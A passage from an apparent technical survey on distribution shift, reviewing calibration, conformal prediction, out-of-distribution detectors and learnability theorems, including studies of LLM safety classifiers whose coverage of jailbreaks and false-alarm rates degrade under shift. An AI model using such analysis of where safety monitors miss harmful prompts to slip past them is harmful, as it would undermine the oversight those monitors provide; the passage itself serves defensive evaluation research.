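For every classifier except DeBERTa, the density ratios collapsed on all three shifts. The source/target classifier separated the two samples perfectly, so it assigned every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of coming from the target, and all 300 weights fell to the minimum of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, they had no effect, and the effective sample size was about 300, its maximum. A developer could easily take this as a sign that the weighting had no downside.

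The collapse went unnoticed partly because Leong's implementation always gave the new input a weight of 1, whereas the method of Tibshirani and colleagues uses the input's own weight. The calibration weights sum to 30, so an input with the maximum weight of 10 would have put $10/40 = 25\%$ of the mass at infinity. That exceeds 10%, so every prediction set would have contained both labels, and the developer would have seen that something was wrong. With the weight fixed at 1, the share was only 3%, and the sets looked normal.

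A control experiment supports the explanation that there were too many features for the sample size. Leong randomly split source prompts into groups of 300 and 200, so there was no shift between them. On Text-Moderation's features, the source/target classifier still reached 94% accuracy on its training data, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was 53%, close to chance. It had memorised the groups, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum. The number of features isn't the whole explanation, because DeBERTa has the same number and its weights did not collapse in this way. Leong did not run this control on the two larger models.

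Reducing the features to 32 dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, stopped the weights from collapsing for those two models. Compared with the unweighted sets, coverage on jailbreaks rose by 33 points to 88.5% for Llama Guard and by 20.5 points to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. (Leong gives Llama Guard's unweighted coverage as 55.5% here, slightly above the figure in the table.) The collapsed weights had already added 2 and 7.5 points, so the reduction contributed about 31 and 13. Leong did not measure the change in coverage for the other shifts.

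It is less clear that the weights became correct. All the calibration prompts were harmless, and all the shifted ones counted as harmful. If a safety classifier's features separate the two, as they should, the source and target may hardly overlap, in which case the true density ratio is close to zero on the calibration set. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions. With that many dimensions and more than 300 prompts, a linear classifier could almost never separate random labels, so the collapse suggests a real difference between the samples. The reduction to 32 dimensions may have hidden that difference.

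The rise in coverage may also have made the prediction sets less useful. A harmless prompt that the classifier considers 80% likely to be harmful has a nonconformity score of 0.8. If such prompts gain enough weight, the threshold rises to 0.8, and a jailbreak that the classifier considers 20% likely to be harmful gets a set with both "safe" and "unsafe". That set counts as correct coverage, though the system has only abstained. Leong did not measure set sizes or the abstention rate.

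The monitor also raised false alarms on ordinary traffic. Its false alarm rate for DeBERTa was 4.3% on harmless prompts from one collection, but 23.4% on a mixture that also included general chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Developers who use a monitor to decide when to collect a target sample may therefore already need a sample of representative harmless traffic to calibrate it.

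Low rates of contamination are harder to detect. In a simulation with DeBERTa-like scores, the monitor reached 80% detection only when 20% of prompts were shifted. CUSUM, a test that accumulates small deviations over time, reached the same rate with 4% shifted, but it needed about 930 prompts, of which about 37 would have been shifted. CUSUM may not work on real traffic. In one run on the mixed harmless prompts, its false alarm rate rose to 100%, but in another it hardly changed, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

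The constructed shifts limit what the detection results show. The monitor had to notice harmful prompts after a long run of harmless ones, so the proportion of each class changed as well as the wording. An alarm did not mean that the classifier had become less accurate. The jailbreaks, a condition Leong calls "temporal", were not a sample of later traffic. Truncating the long conversations at 1,000 characters left 200 of the 300 examples with no harmful text. In samples that Leong checked by hand, 14–20% of the paraphrases and 20–30% of the mixed-language prompts were refusals by the language model that was meant to write them.

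The coverage results have a related problem. Every calibration prompt has one label and every shifted prompt has the other, so the experiment cannot test whether the shift was purely covariate. The collapse of the weights convincingly shows how density-ratio estimation can fail, but the size of the recovery is much weaker evidence of what a real deployment would gain.

### Substitutes for a target sample

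A developer who can't sample the target may be able to sample something like it. Gong and colleagues use labelled data from several domains, such as different hospitals or styles of image. With $w$ for the density ratio between the target and the calibration data $C$, and $\ell$ for the calibration loss, they show that

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_C[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\bigr| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_C(w)\;\mathbb{E}_C[\ell^2]}.$$

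For the new hospital, the variance of $w$ is 2.78 if the developer calibrates on the original source. If the developer instead pools equal numbers of scans from three hospitals, where portable machines supply 10%, 50% and 70% of scans, the pool is 43% portable and the variance falls to 0.11. Pooling helps even if the developer doesn't know the new hospital's mix, as long as the pool includes hospitals with lower and higher shares of portable scans than the new one.

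The method then groups the pooled data by feature similarity and fits a separate temperature to each group. A new input gets the temperature of the nearest group. If the groups separated portable scans from standard ones, each kind of scan would get its own correction, as it did with density-aware calibration. On Office-Home, which has four visual styles, the calibration error was 8.86 percentage points lower than with methods that use unlabelled target images.

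This is a strong result for a method without target data, though it had labelled images from additional styles instead. It also needs at least one calibration domain that resembles the target. A scan of the third kind would still receive the temperature of the nearest group, however far away that was. (A second version predicts the temperature by regression and can extrapolate, but has no data out there to learn from.)

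Labelled data from several domains can be expensive, and altering the source data is cheaper. In 2021, before their density-aware method, Tomani and colleagues proposed fitting a calibration method to perturbed held-out images. The labels stay valid as long as the perturbation doesn't hide the object. This approach needs no target sample, but the developer has to guess what the target data will look like. If the developer degraded standard scans until 60% of the calibration set behaved like portable ones, temperature scaling would give $T\approx1.65$, the same value as weighted fitting with a sample from the new hospital. Less degradation would make the temperature too low for that hospital, and more would make it too high.

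*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) makes such guesses for robots that follow written instructions. It builds on SAFE, an earlier system that uses the internal features of the robot's control model to estimate, at each moment, the risk that the task will fail. SAFE sets an alarm threshold for each moment by conformal prediction on successful runs. That threshold can be wrong if the robot's new surroundings differ from those in these calibration runs.

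SAFECAST adds contrast sets, which are runs with small, deliberate changes, to the data for both the risk estimator and the threshold. The researchers place distracting objects in the scene or reword the instruction while keeping the task the same. The robot then tries again, because its actions may differ, and they record whether it succeeds. They chose the changes to resemble what they expected in deployment, but they don't assume that the altered runs are exchangeable with deployed ones, so the conformal guarantee does not carry over.

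The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures the system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Each score is an average over nine alarm thresholds. π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA are robot control models.

| Setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.713 | 0.753 | 0.527 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.831 |
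| Real robot, π0 | 0.409 | 0.541 | 0.732 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.765 |

The altered runs helped in every setting, most of all on the real robot, where the new conditions included unfamiliar objects, clutter, different lighting and new tasks. But with π0 on the real robot, always predicting failure would still have given a much higher F1. That rule is useless for deciding when to intervene, and its F1 is high because failures were common, but the comparison shows how poorly the thresholds suited the new conditions. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report improved ROC-AUC in all four settings. They compute it from the same nine thresholds, and by their calculation always predicting failure scores 0, so these figures aren't comparable with the AUROC of the detectors above.

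## Does distance from the training data predict error?

Without a target sample or a good substitute for one, a method can only compare each input with the source data. Detectors and distance-based corrections both assume that the classifier is more likely to be wrong about inputs farther from that data. This assumption fails for distant inputs that the classifier gets right and for nearby inputs that it gets wrong.

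### Four cases at the new hospital

In the density-aware calibration example, standard scans were 0.2 from their neighbours in the training data and portable scans were 0.6 away. If we count the portable scans as far and the standard ones as near, 100 scans at the new hospital divide as follows.

| Case | Example | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| Far and wrong | A portable scan too blurred for the classifier to read | 24 |
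| Far but right | A portable scan with an obvious tumour | 36 |
| Near but wrong | A standard scan with a nodule that the classifier misses | 2 |
| Near and right | A routine standard scan | 38 |

Distance helps predict error here, since the classifier misreads 40% of the far scans and 5% of the near ones. If we pick one misread scan and one correctly read scan at random, the misread one is farther from the training data 72% of the time, counting ties as half. The classifier still reads most of the far scans correctly, though, and the relation between distance and error can easily disappear. If the new hospital's standard scanners produced brighter images that moved those scans to a distance of 0.6 too, every scan would be equally far away and the 72% would fall to 50%.

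The AUROC in detection papers usually measures how well a score separates source inputs from OOD ones, whether or not the classifier gets them right. For new classes, this is nearly the same as measuring how well the score predicts error, because any answer the classifier gives is wrong. Under covariate shift, the classifier can be as accurate on OOD inputs as on source inputs, so a score can separate the two perfectly and still predict error no better than chance.

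### Dogs among the cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no detector built on an ordinary classifier tests whether an input comes from a different distribution. Distance-based detectors test whether the input's features are unusual, and confidence-based ones test whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose.

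Their simplest example is a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images from those classes correctly. When they tested it on pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because the training task didn't require the network to tell cats from dogs. The network mislabels every dog because it has no dog class, even though most of the dogs' features are near the training data.

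Confidence can fail in the same way. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with confidences that looked just like those for real trucks.

These networks were trained on only two or three classes, a task that requires little variety in their features. Li and colleagues therefore also tested four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each one, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and OOD images, then measured its AUROC on images it had not seen. Even the oracle made errors on the harder OOD collections. They call the gap between its AUROC and a perfect score irreducible, meaning that no method based on those features could remove it. That may be slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear and uses only the network's last layer of features. A more flexible classifier, or one that used earlier layers,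 might do better.

Classifiers can also have low confidence on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new classes, with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, the softmax score missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

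The model does not always misclassify the examples a detector misses, though. Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, confidence-based scores missed at least 95% of examples from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART may have classified many of those examples correctly.

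### Which features matter depends on what arrives

Some of the errors occurred even though the features contained the information needed to separate familiar images from OOD ones. The Mahalanobis distance combines all the features, including many that don't help with this. Li and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on both kinds of image together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

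The choice of components didn't transfer to other datasets. With one of the transformers, the 32 components that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made detection significantly worse on two other collections, one of textures and one of plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which try to reduce the effect of irrelevant features using only source data, gave the transformers little or no improvement.

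A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a scan has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 among familiar scans, and scans of the third kind differ from familiar ones in only one feature, by four standard deviations. Distance in that feature separates the two kinds with an AUROC of 99.5%. Distance over all 512 features gives about 64%, because random variation in the other 511 obscures the difference. But a detector that uses only that one feature does no better than chance on scans that differ only in another feature.

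The source scans can't show which feature will matter, because that depends on which target scans arrive later, but an unlabelled batch of target scans can. In a batch of 500 scans that included 50 of the third kind, the average of the important feature would move by 0.4, more than five standard errors, while the averages of the other features would stay close to their source values.

Li and colleagues similarly argue that deciding whether an input comes from the source or from some other distribution requires knowing how likely it is under each. This comparison is the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which importance weighting also uses, and even a perfect model of the source density $p(x)$ supplies only the denominator. In their example, source inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An input at $-3$ is far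 from the source's centre, but it is about 3,000 times more likely under the source than under the other distribution. Distance from the source's centre has an AUROC of 85.5% in this example, compared with 92.1% for the density ratio.

A better model of the source distribution can make detection worse. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix. This made the underlying Gaussian model fit ImageNet features less well, but the detector's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

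Training on examples of OOD data helps only if they resemble the OOD data the model later encounters. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network successfully assigned bottles and cans to the third class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

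### Detectors on covariate-shifted ImageNet

Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, tested whether existing detectors notice covariate shift. They used four collections of shifted images, all of ImageNet classes:

- ImageNet-V2 is a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by the original procedure.
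- GenImage contains images that generative models produced.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sketches and other renditions.
- ImageNet-C contains photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions.

The table gives the AUROC, as a percentage, for some of the 14 detectors tested without any shifted training data. All of them used the same vision transformer.

| Detector | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
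|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.5 | 59.2 | 67.0 | 74.7 |
| ReAct | 56.7 | 55.9 | 81.1 | 75.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.3 | 59.5 | 86.0 | 75.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.6 | 59.4 | 86.0 | 75.1 |
| ViM | 57.9 | 56.0 | 87.1 | 76.3 |

No detector was much better than chance on the first two collections. The Mahalanobis detector would have to flag 93% of ordinary ImageNet images to catch 95% of ImageNet-V2 images. On ImageNet-C, eight of the 14 detectors had an AUROC between 74% and 76%. If the scores of clean and corrupted images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 75% would catch about a quarter of the corrupted images while flagging 5% of the clean ones.

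Gabetni and colleagues conclude that detectors without shifted training data are unreliable for small shifts. This is convincing as a claim about detecting shifts, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the images a detector rates as unfamiliar are the ones the classifier gets wrong. A low detection score on ImageNet-V2 would do no harm if the classifier were as accurate there as on the original images.

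They also found that distance depends on the network layer where it is measured. They computed the cosine distance between the average features of ordinary ImageNet images and those of each shifted collection. In a middle layer, this distance hardly reflected how severely the images in ImageNet-C were corrupted. It was 0.071 for the mildest corruptions, 0.074 for the most severe, and as low as 0.065 in between. In the last layer, it rose steadily with severity, from 0.22 to 0.38. ImageNet-R was closer to ordinary images than any level of ImageNet-C in the middle layer, but in the last layer only the most severe level was farther away than ImageNet-R.

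### Finding the shift with an unlabelled pool

The paper's own method, S-PUNA, learns what the shift looks like from target data. It uses positive–unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of two. Here the labelled class consists of 1,000 ordinary ImageNet images. The mixture contains 7,000 more ordinary images and 7,000 shifted ones, without marks to show which are which. The steps are:

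1. Compute features for every image in a middle layer of a vision transformer.
2. Rank the unlabelled images by their distance from the ordinary ones. Provisionally label the 30 nearest as ordinary and the 30 farthest as shifted.
3. For each remaining image, compare its average distance to its 100 nearest neighbours in the ordinary group with the same average for the shifted group.
4. Add the 1,500 clearest cases to each group, and repeat from step 3.
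5. Stop when the spectral entropy of the shifted group falls.
6. Train a small network to separate the two groups.

The spectral entropy measures how evenly the features vary in different directions. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the eigenvalues of the group's covariance matrix, scaled to add up to 1, it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i.$$

A few ordinary images that slip into the shifted group add variation in one direction, towards the ordinary group. This can make the spread less even and so lower the entropy, but it doesn't always do so, contrary to what Gabetni and colleagues state. If the shifted images have variances of 9 and 1 in two directions and the ordinary images add 1 to the smaller variance, the spread becomes more even and the entropy rises.

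The method still worked very well in their tests. The next table gives its AUROC in per cent. Each row is the shifted collection in the unlabelled pool, and each column is the collection used for testing.

| Shifted images in the pool | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 96.4 | 91.0 | 81.0 | 70.0 |
| GenImage | 89.7 | 99.4 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 79.2 | 87.3 | 97.3 | 68.2 |
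| ImageNet-C | 62.8 | 56.8 | 71.2 | 99.7 |

When the pool contained the same shift as the test, the AUROC was above 96% every time, even on the two collections where source-only detectors were close to chance. The features therefore contained the necessary information, but the source-only detectors had no way to find it. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results from selecting features with OOD data.

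The method transfers to only some other shifts, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it "transfers robustly" is too generous. Training on ImageNet-V2 helped on GenImage, and vice versa. But on ImageNet-C, a detector trained on any other shift did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance, which needs no shifted images. The same was true on ImageNet-R.

S-PUNA still worked when the pool contained fewer shifted images. Its average AUROC was 98.2% when they made up half the pool and 91.6% when they made up 5%. It was much more sensitive to the number of images used to start each group. Raising that number from 30 to 100 lowered the AUROC on ImageNet-V2 from 96% to 50%. A developer without labels would have no easy way to notice the drop.

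The differences that S-PUNA detects may not affect the classifier's error. On a version of the test based on TinyImageNet, one variant of S-PUNA separated that dataset's very small images from the matching ImageNet-V2 photographs with an AUROC of 100%. Gabetni and colleagues class this shift as small, so the method may have detected only a difference in resolution.

### Counting harmless shifts as familiar

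The full-spectrum version of the OpenOOD benchmark counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as familiar, while the benchmark of Gabetni and colleagues counts them as unfamiliar, so no threshold on one score can satisfy both. For example, the Mahalanobis detector's 86% on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sketches of known classes, is a success in the benchmark of Gabetni and colleagues but a problem under full-spectrum rules.

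If a share $a$ of the familiar images are clean and the rest are shifted, the full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{full}} = a\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} + (1-a)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{shifted}}.$$

The first term compares new classes with clean familiar images, and the second compares them with shifted familiar images. Guglielmo and Masana took their familiar images only from the source test set, so their results cover only the first term. Their detector, RAS, which has no settings to tune, had an AUROC of 86.6% with a ResNet-50. If half of the familiar images were shifted, and RAS separated new classes from those no better than chance, its AUROC would fall to 68.3%.

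A 2026 study of language models carries out what amounts to a full-spectrum test, and the effect there is even larger.

### Safe prompts that look unfamiliar

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses distance from safe data as a sign of harm. Developers usually train safety classifiers on examples of unsafe text, but new attacks may not resemble those examples. The study's detectors learn from safe data alone, about 206,000 examples for each language model.

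The simpler of their two detectors starts from the model's internal state at the end of its response. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe that state with a long list of features of which few are active at once, converts it to a vector $z(x)$. For some of the models, this has 16,384 features with about 100 active. The method groups the safe examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often. The score of a new input is its distance from the nearest cluster centre $\mu_c$ over those features:

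$$s(x) = \|m \odot (z(x) - \mu_c)\|_1,$$

where $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that selects the features. The second detector learns a separate selection for each cluster. Chen and colleagues argue that this can work despite the number of features because nearby examples share most of their active ones. In three of the models, about 20 directions typically explained 90% of the variation within a cluster.

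The tests of both detectors covered six language models, with requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks as the unsafe data. The simpler detector had an AUROC between 85.6% and 93.7% on the five larger models and 76.2% on the smallest. The plain Mahalanobis distance scored slightly lower on most of them. A supervised classifier trained on unsafe examples reached at least 97% on all six.

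The safe examples in that test came from the same sources as the training data. Chen and colleagues then added safe text from two unfamiliar sources, a set of commonsense questions and a set of ordinary requests for help. The table shows the effect on the simpler detector's AUROC, in per cent.

| Model | Familiar safe data only | With unfamiliar safe data | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 76.2 | 26.5 | 98.6 |
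| Ministral-8B | 91.4 | 52.2 | 97.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 93.7 | 71.2 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.5 | 38.6 | 98.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 90.0 | 75.0 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85.6 | 45.4 | 96.2 |

For three of the six models, the AUROC fell below 50%, so the detector scored safe examples as farther from the training data than unsafe ones more than half the time. The detector measured how unusual the text was, and much of the unusual text was harmless.

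The last column shows the effect of a small labelled sample, 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar safe data. Chen and colleagues used it to rescale and shift the scores separately within each cluster. This works because unsafe examples gather in a few clusters and unfamiliar safe examples gather in a few others, so the calibrated detector can raise the score of everything in a cluster where unsafe examples are common. Much of the improvement may therefore come from knowing which region an example lies in, and less from knowing how far out it is.

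One per cent is a modest amount to label, and the recovery is impressive. But it requires labelled target data, the highest level on the scale of access. The sample also came from the same unfamiliar sources as the test, so the last column doesn't show how the detector would treat safe text from another source.

### What defenders of distance can reply

Even an imperfect detector based on distance could be useful for ranking inputs by risk. Distance does rank them this way at the new hospital, and density-aware calibration modestly reduced the average calibration error on corrupted images, where distance and error rise together. But the ranking was close to random for the dogs and backwards for three of the language models. A developer with only source data can't tell in advance which of these cases a new shift will resemble. Ranking is also not enough to set confidence, which requires inputs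 with the same score to be right equally often in source and target, a requirement similar to the expectation consistency condition.

Better features help but have not solved the problem. A detector that uses the largest logit missed 80% of the images in ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50, and 45% with ViT-G/14, a much larger transformer pre-trained on images from the internet. Li and colleagues found that even with ViT-G/14, the oracle's error was above 5%, and the best existing detector did much worse than the oracle.

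Part of the gain may come from networks having already trained on target images. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and networks that had trained on that collection first had a much higher AUROC with almost no change in accuracy. A more accurate network also doesn't always work well with an existing detector. Guglielmo and Masana report that ASH-S, which rescales a network's features, had an AUROC of 89.7% with a ResNet-50 but 22.7% with a vision transformer, whose features can be negative. In the language-model study, the largest model was among the three whose ranking was backwards.

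Flagging generously makes sense if a radiologist can check a scan in a minute and a missed tumour could be fatal, but a detector based on distance may not separate the scans worth checking from the rest. Reading the new hospital's 60 portable scans by hand prevents 24 mistakes, or one for every 2.5 scans. Reading the 40 brighter standard scans from the earlier example prevents only two, or one for every 20. If preventing a mistake is worth ten readings, the portable scans are worth reading by hand and the brighter standard scans are not. Both kinds lie at a distance of 0.6, so the detector has to flag both or neither.

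Training a classifier to abstain can make it less accurate on inputs it should still classify. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on covariate-shifted images of the known classes fell by more than 10%.

For a language model, a false alarm could mean refusing a legitimate request, and safe requests usually far outnumber unsafe ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are unsafe. With a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe prompts, the simpler detector catches 46% of unsafe ones on LLaMA3-8B, so it would flag 46 unsafe prompts and 495 safe ones. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check. Unfamiliar safe prompts cause many more false alarms. Across the six models, the false alarm rate on benign data ranged from 12% to 92% before calibration, and calibrating with the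 labelled sample reduced it to 4.1% or less.

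## What can be guaranteed without target samples?

A developer who has only source data can't tell in advance whether distance will predict errors on a new target. Several theorems show that no source-only method can work on every target of a certain kind, because the same source data are consistent with targets that need opposite answers. Other theorems show that source data can be enough, but only under assumptions about the target that the source data can't confirm.

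### Why covariate shift is not enough

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study learners that have labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, list that paper's assumptions as covariate shift, a bounded weight ratio and realisability. The bound means that no kind of input is far more common in the target than in the source. Realisability means that some classifier in the learner's chosen family makes no errors on the target. Even under these assumptions, Ben-David and Urner prove that the learner needs very large samples. Most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the learner then needs only as many labelled source examples as ordinary learning theory requires.

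A simplified example shows why the target inputs matter. Suppose there are a million possible scans, half healthy and half diseased, and similar scans are no more likely to share a label than any others. In the source, every scan is equally likely. The target contains either only the healthy scans or only the diseased ones, and the learner doesn't know which. Covariate shift holds, the density ratio is never above 2, and a classifier that gives every scan the same label can be perfect on the target.

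A learner with 1,000 labelled source scans and no target data knows the labels of 0.1% of all scans. It can only guess the rest, so its expected error on the target is 49.95%. If it also has 10,000 unlabelled target scans, about

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 10{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

of them will match a labelled source scan, and a single match reveals the label of the whole target. Ten labelled scans and a million unlabelled ones would give the same expected number of matches.

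This rules out any source-only guarantee whose sample size depends only on how simple the family of classifiers is. Guarantees may still be possible for tasks where similar scans usually share a label, because the learner could then infer the labels of unseen scans.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben David, Lu and colleagues, gives an older example in which the source and target look alike. In a version with numbers, the source inputs are 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.98, all with label 1. The target inputs are 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, all with label 0. The learner chooses a threshold and assigns label 1 to every input at or below it.

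No input occurs in both distributions, so one labelling rule fits both and covariate shift holds. Threshold classifiers can barely distinguish the two distributions, since the shares of inputs in any interval differ by at most 2 percentage points. Yet the best source classifier puts the threshold at the top of the range, where it makes no errors on the source and misclassifies every target input. A threshold below zero would make no errors on the target. The missing condition is that a single classifier in the family does well on both distributions, which is impossible here because the source and target error rates add up to at least 98% for every threshold.

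Ben David and colleagues also prove that reweighting can greatly help on one task and badly harm on another, even when the learner has the same data in both. Suppose that 60% of source inputs are low numbers with label 1, the other 40% are high numbers with label 0, and the learner must give every input the same label. All the target inputs are high, but none of them occurs in the source. Reweighting by region changes the learner's answer from 1 to 0. The new answer is right for every target input if they have the same label as their neighbours in the source, and wrong for every one if they have the opposite label. The learner can't tell which is the case from unlabelled target inputs.

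These are worst cases, and real tasks may be easier. Dong and Liu (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead average over a probability distribution of possible tasks. They measure how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen its source and target samples, and prove that this uncertainty sets a lower bound on any learner's error. In the million-scan construction, the uncertainty about an unmatched target scan is one bit until the first match and zero afterwards. To calculate the uncertainty for a real task, a developer would have to assign a probability to each possible task.

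### When source data are enough

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their learner has $n$ labelled source examples and a family of models with $d$ parameters. The family is well specified if some parameter value $\beta^*$ gives the true $P(Y\mid X)$. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed source labels most probable, without using weights or target data.

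Let $I_P$ and $I_Q$ be the Fisher information matrices for the source and target, which measure how much an example reveals about each parameter. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the excess loss on the target is at most

$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_Q I_P^{-1})\,\log(d/\delta)}{n},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Besides a well-specified family, the theorem requires $n$ to exceed a threshold that depends on the problem. The first and second derivatives of the average loss must settle near their expected values as the sample grows, the third derivatives must be bounded, and the loss must have a single minimum. The density ratio can be unbounded.

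A second theorem shows that no estimator that learns from the source labels can improve on the trace divided by $n$ by more than a constant factor, in the worst case over parameters near a given value. The theorem assumes that the Fisher information is invertible and changes smoothly with the parameters, and that the excess loss is convex. The two input distributions are fixed, so this lower bound applies even to an estimator designed with full knowledge of the target inputs.

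For linear regression, let the source inputs be standard normal in $d$ dimensions and the target inputs have the same spread but a mean shifted by $\alpha$. The trace is then $\|\alpha\|^2 + d$. In 10 dimensions, a shift of length 10 raises it from 10 to 110, so maximum likelihood needs about 11 times as many source examples for the same error. Importance weighting does far worse because the average squared weight is $e^{100}$, about $10^{43}$, which no realistic sample size could offset.

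The theorems make different assumptions about the family, so they do not conflict. In the million-scan construction, a constant classifier can be perfect on the target but gets half of the source wrong, so the family doesn't contain the true rule for both. A family that contained it would need about a million parameters, so the bound of Ge and colleagues would be useful only with more than a million source examples. In the threshold example, too, no classifier is right on both distributions.

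In the scanner example, whether maximum likelihood on source data gives the right answer for the new hospital depends on the model family. A model that estimates the classifier's accuracy separately for each type of scanner gets 95% and 60%, which are right at every hospital. A model with one rate for all scans gets 91.5% however many source scans the developer collects, but the best single rate for the new hospital is 74%, which it would get if the source scans were weighted by the density ratio. Ge and colleagues prove that there are misspecified cases like this, where maximum likelihood converges to the wrong answer and its weighted version to the right one. Their error bound for the weighted version requires a limit on the density ratio.

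Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so flexible that they come close to being well specified. But every parameter that matters on the target must also affect the source labels, and a more flexible model is less likely to meet this condition. For example, no source data would inform a separate rate for the third kind of scan, so $I_P$ would not be invertible. Source data can't confirm that a simpler family is correct either. If all source inputs lie between 0 and 1, the rule $y=x$ fits them as well as a rule that equals $x$ up to 1 and $2x-1$ beyond it, but at $x=3$ the two rules give 3 and 5.

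### Whether a detector can learn to flag what it has never seen

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when source data alone are enough to learn a detector. If a share $\alpha$ of the inputs at deployment is novel, the risk of a classifier $h$ that can also flag inputs is

$$R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

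where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its average loss on familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its average loss on novel ones. Detection is learnable over a collection of familiar and novel distributions if a single algorithm approaches the lowest risk in its family $\mathcal{H}$ as the source sample grows, at a rate that holds for the entire collection.

Learnability requires that for every distribution in the collection and every $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1,

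$$\inf_{h\in\mathcal H} R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h\in\mathcal H} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h\in\mathcal H} R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

This condition is also sufficient if there is just one familiar distribution and one novel distribution, in unknown proportions. It means that the family can do as well as possible on familiar and novel inputs at the same time.

The condition fails when familiar and new scans overlap. Suppose that 10% of familiar scans look exactly like 20% of the scans that show a new disease, and that the detector handles all other scans perfectly. If a share $\alpha$ of all scans show the new disease, flagging the ambiguous scans adds $0.1(1-\alpha)$ to the risk, and accepting them adds $0.2\alpha$. Accepting them is better if $\alpha < 1/3$, and flagging them is better if $\alpha > 1/3$. The source data contain no information about $\alpha$, so no algorithm that uses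 only source data can always make the better choice.

Fang and colleagues derive two main impossibility theorems:

- If the collection includes every possible pair of distributions, detection is not learnable for any family that offers at least two ways of dividing inputs into accepted and flagged.
- If the collection includes only pairs that don't overlap, detection is still not learnable when three conditions hold. For every input, the family contains a classifier that flags it. The family has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility. And there is no upper limit on how many inputs its classifiers can accept.

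The second theorem covers detectors built from fully connected networks of a fixed size. Fang and colleagues show that, for these detectors, detection is learnable over all non-overlapping pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and without further assumptions a detector might have to be trained on a large share of the familiar ones.

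Similar theorems hold for AUROC, which does not depend on the share $\alpha$ of novel inputs, so not knowing $\alpha$ is only part of the problem. Different novel distributions can also require different rankings of the same inputs. For example, a set of features that helped to detect one OOD collection made detection worse on others.

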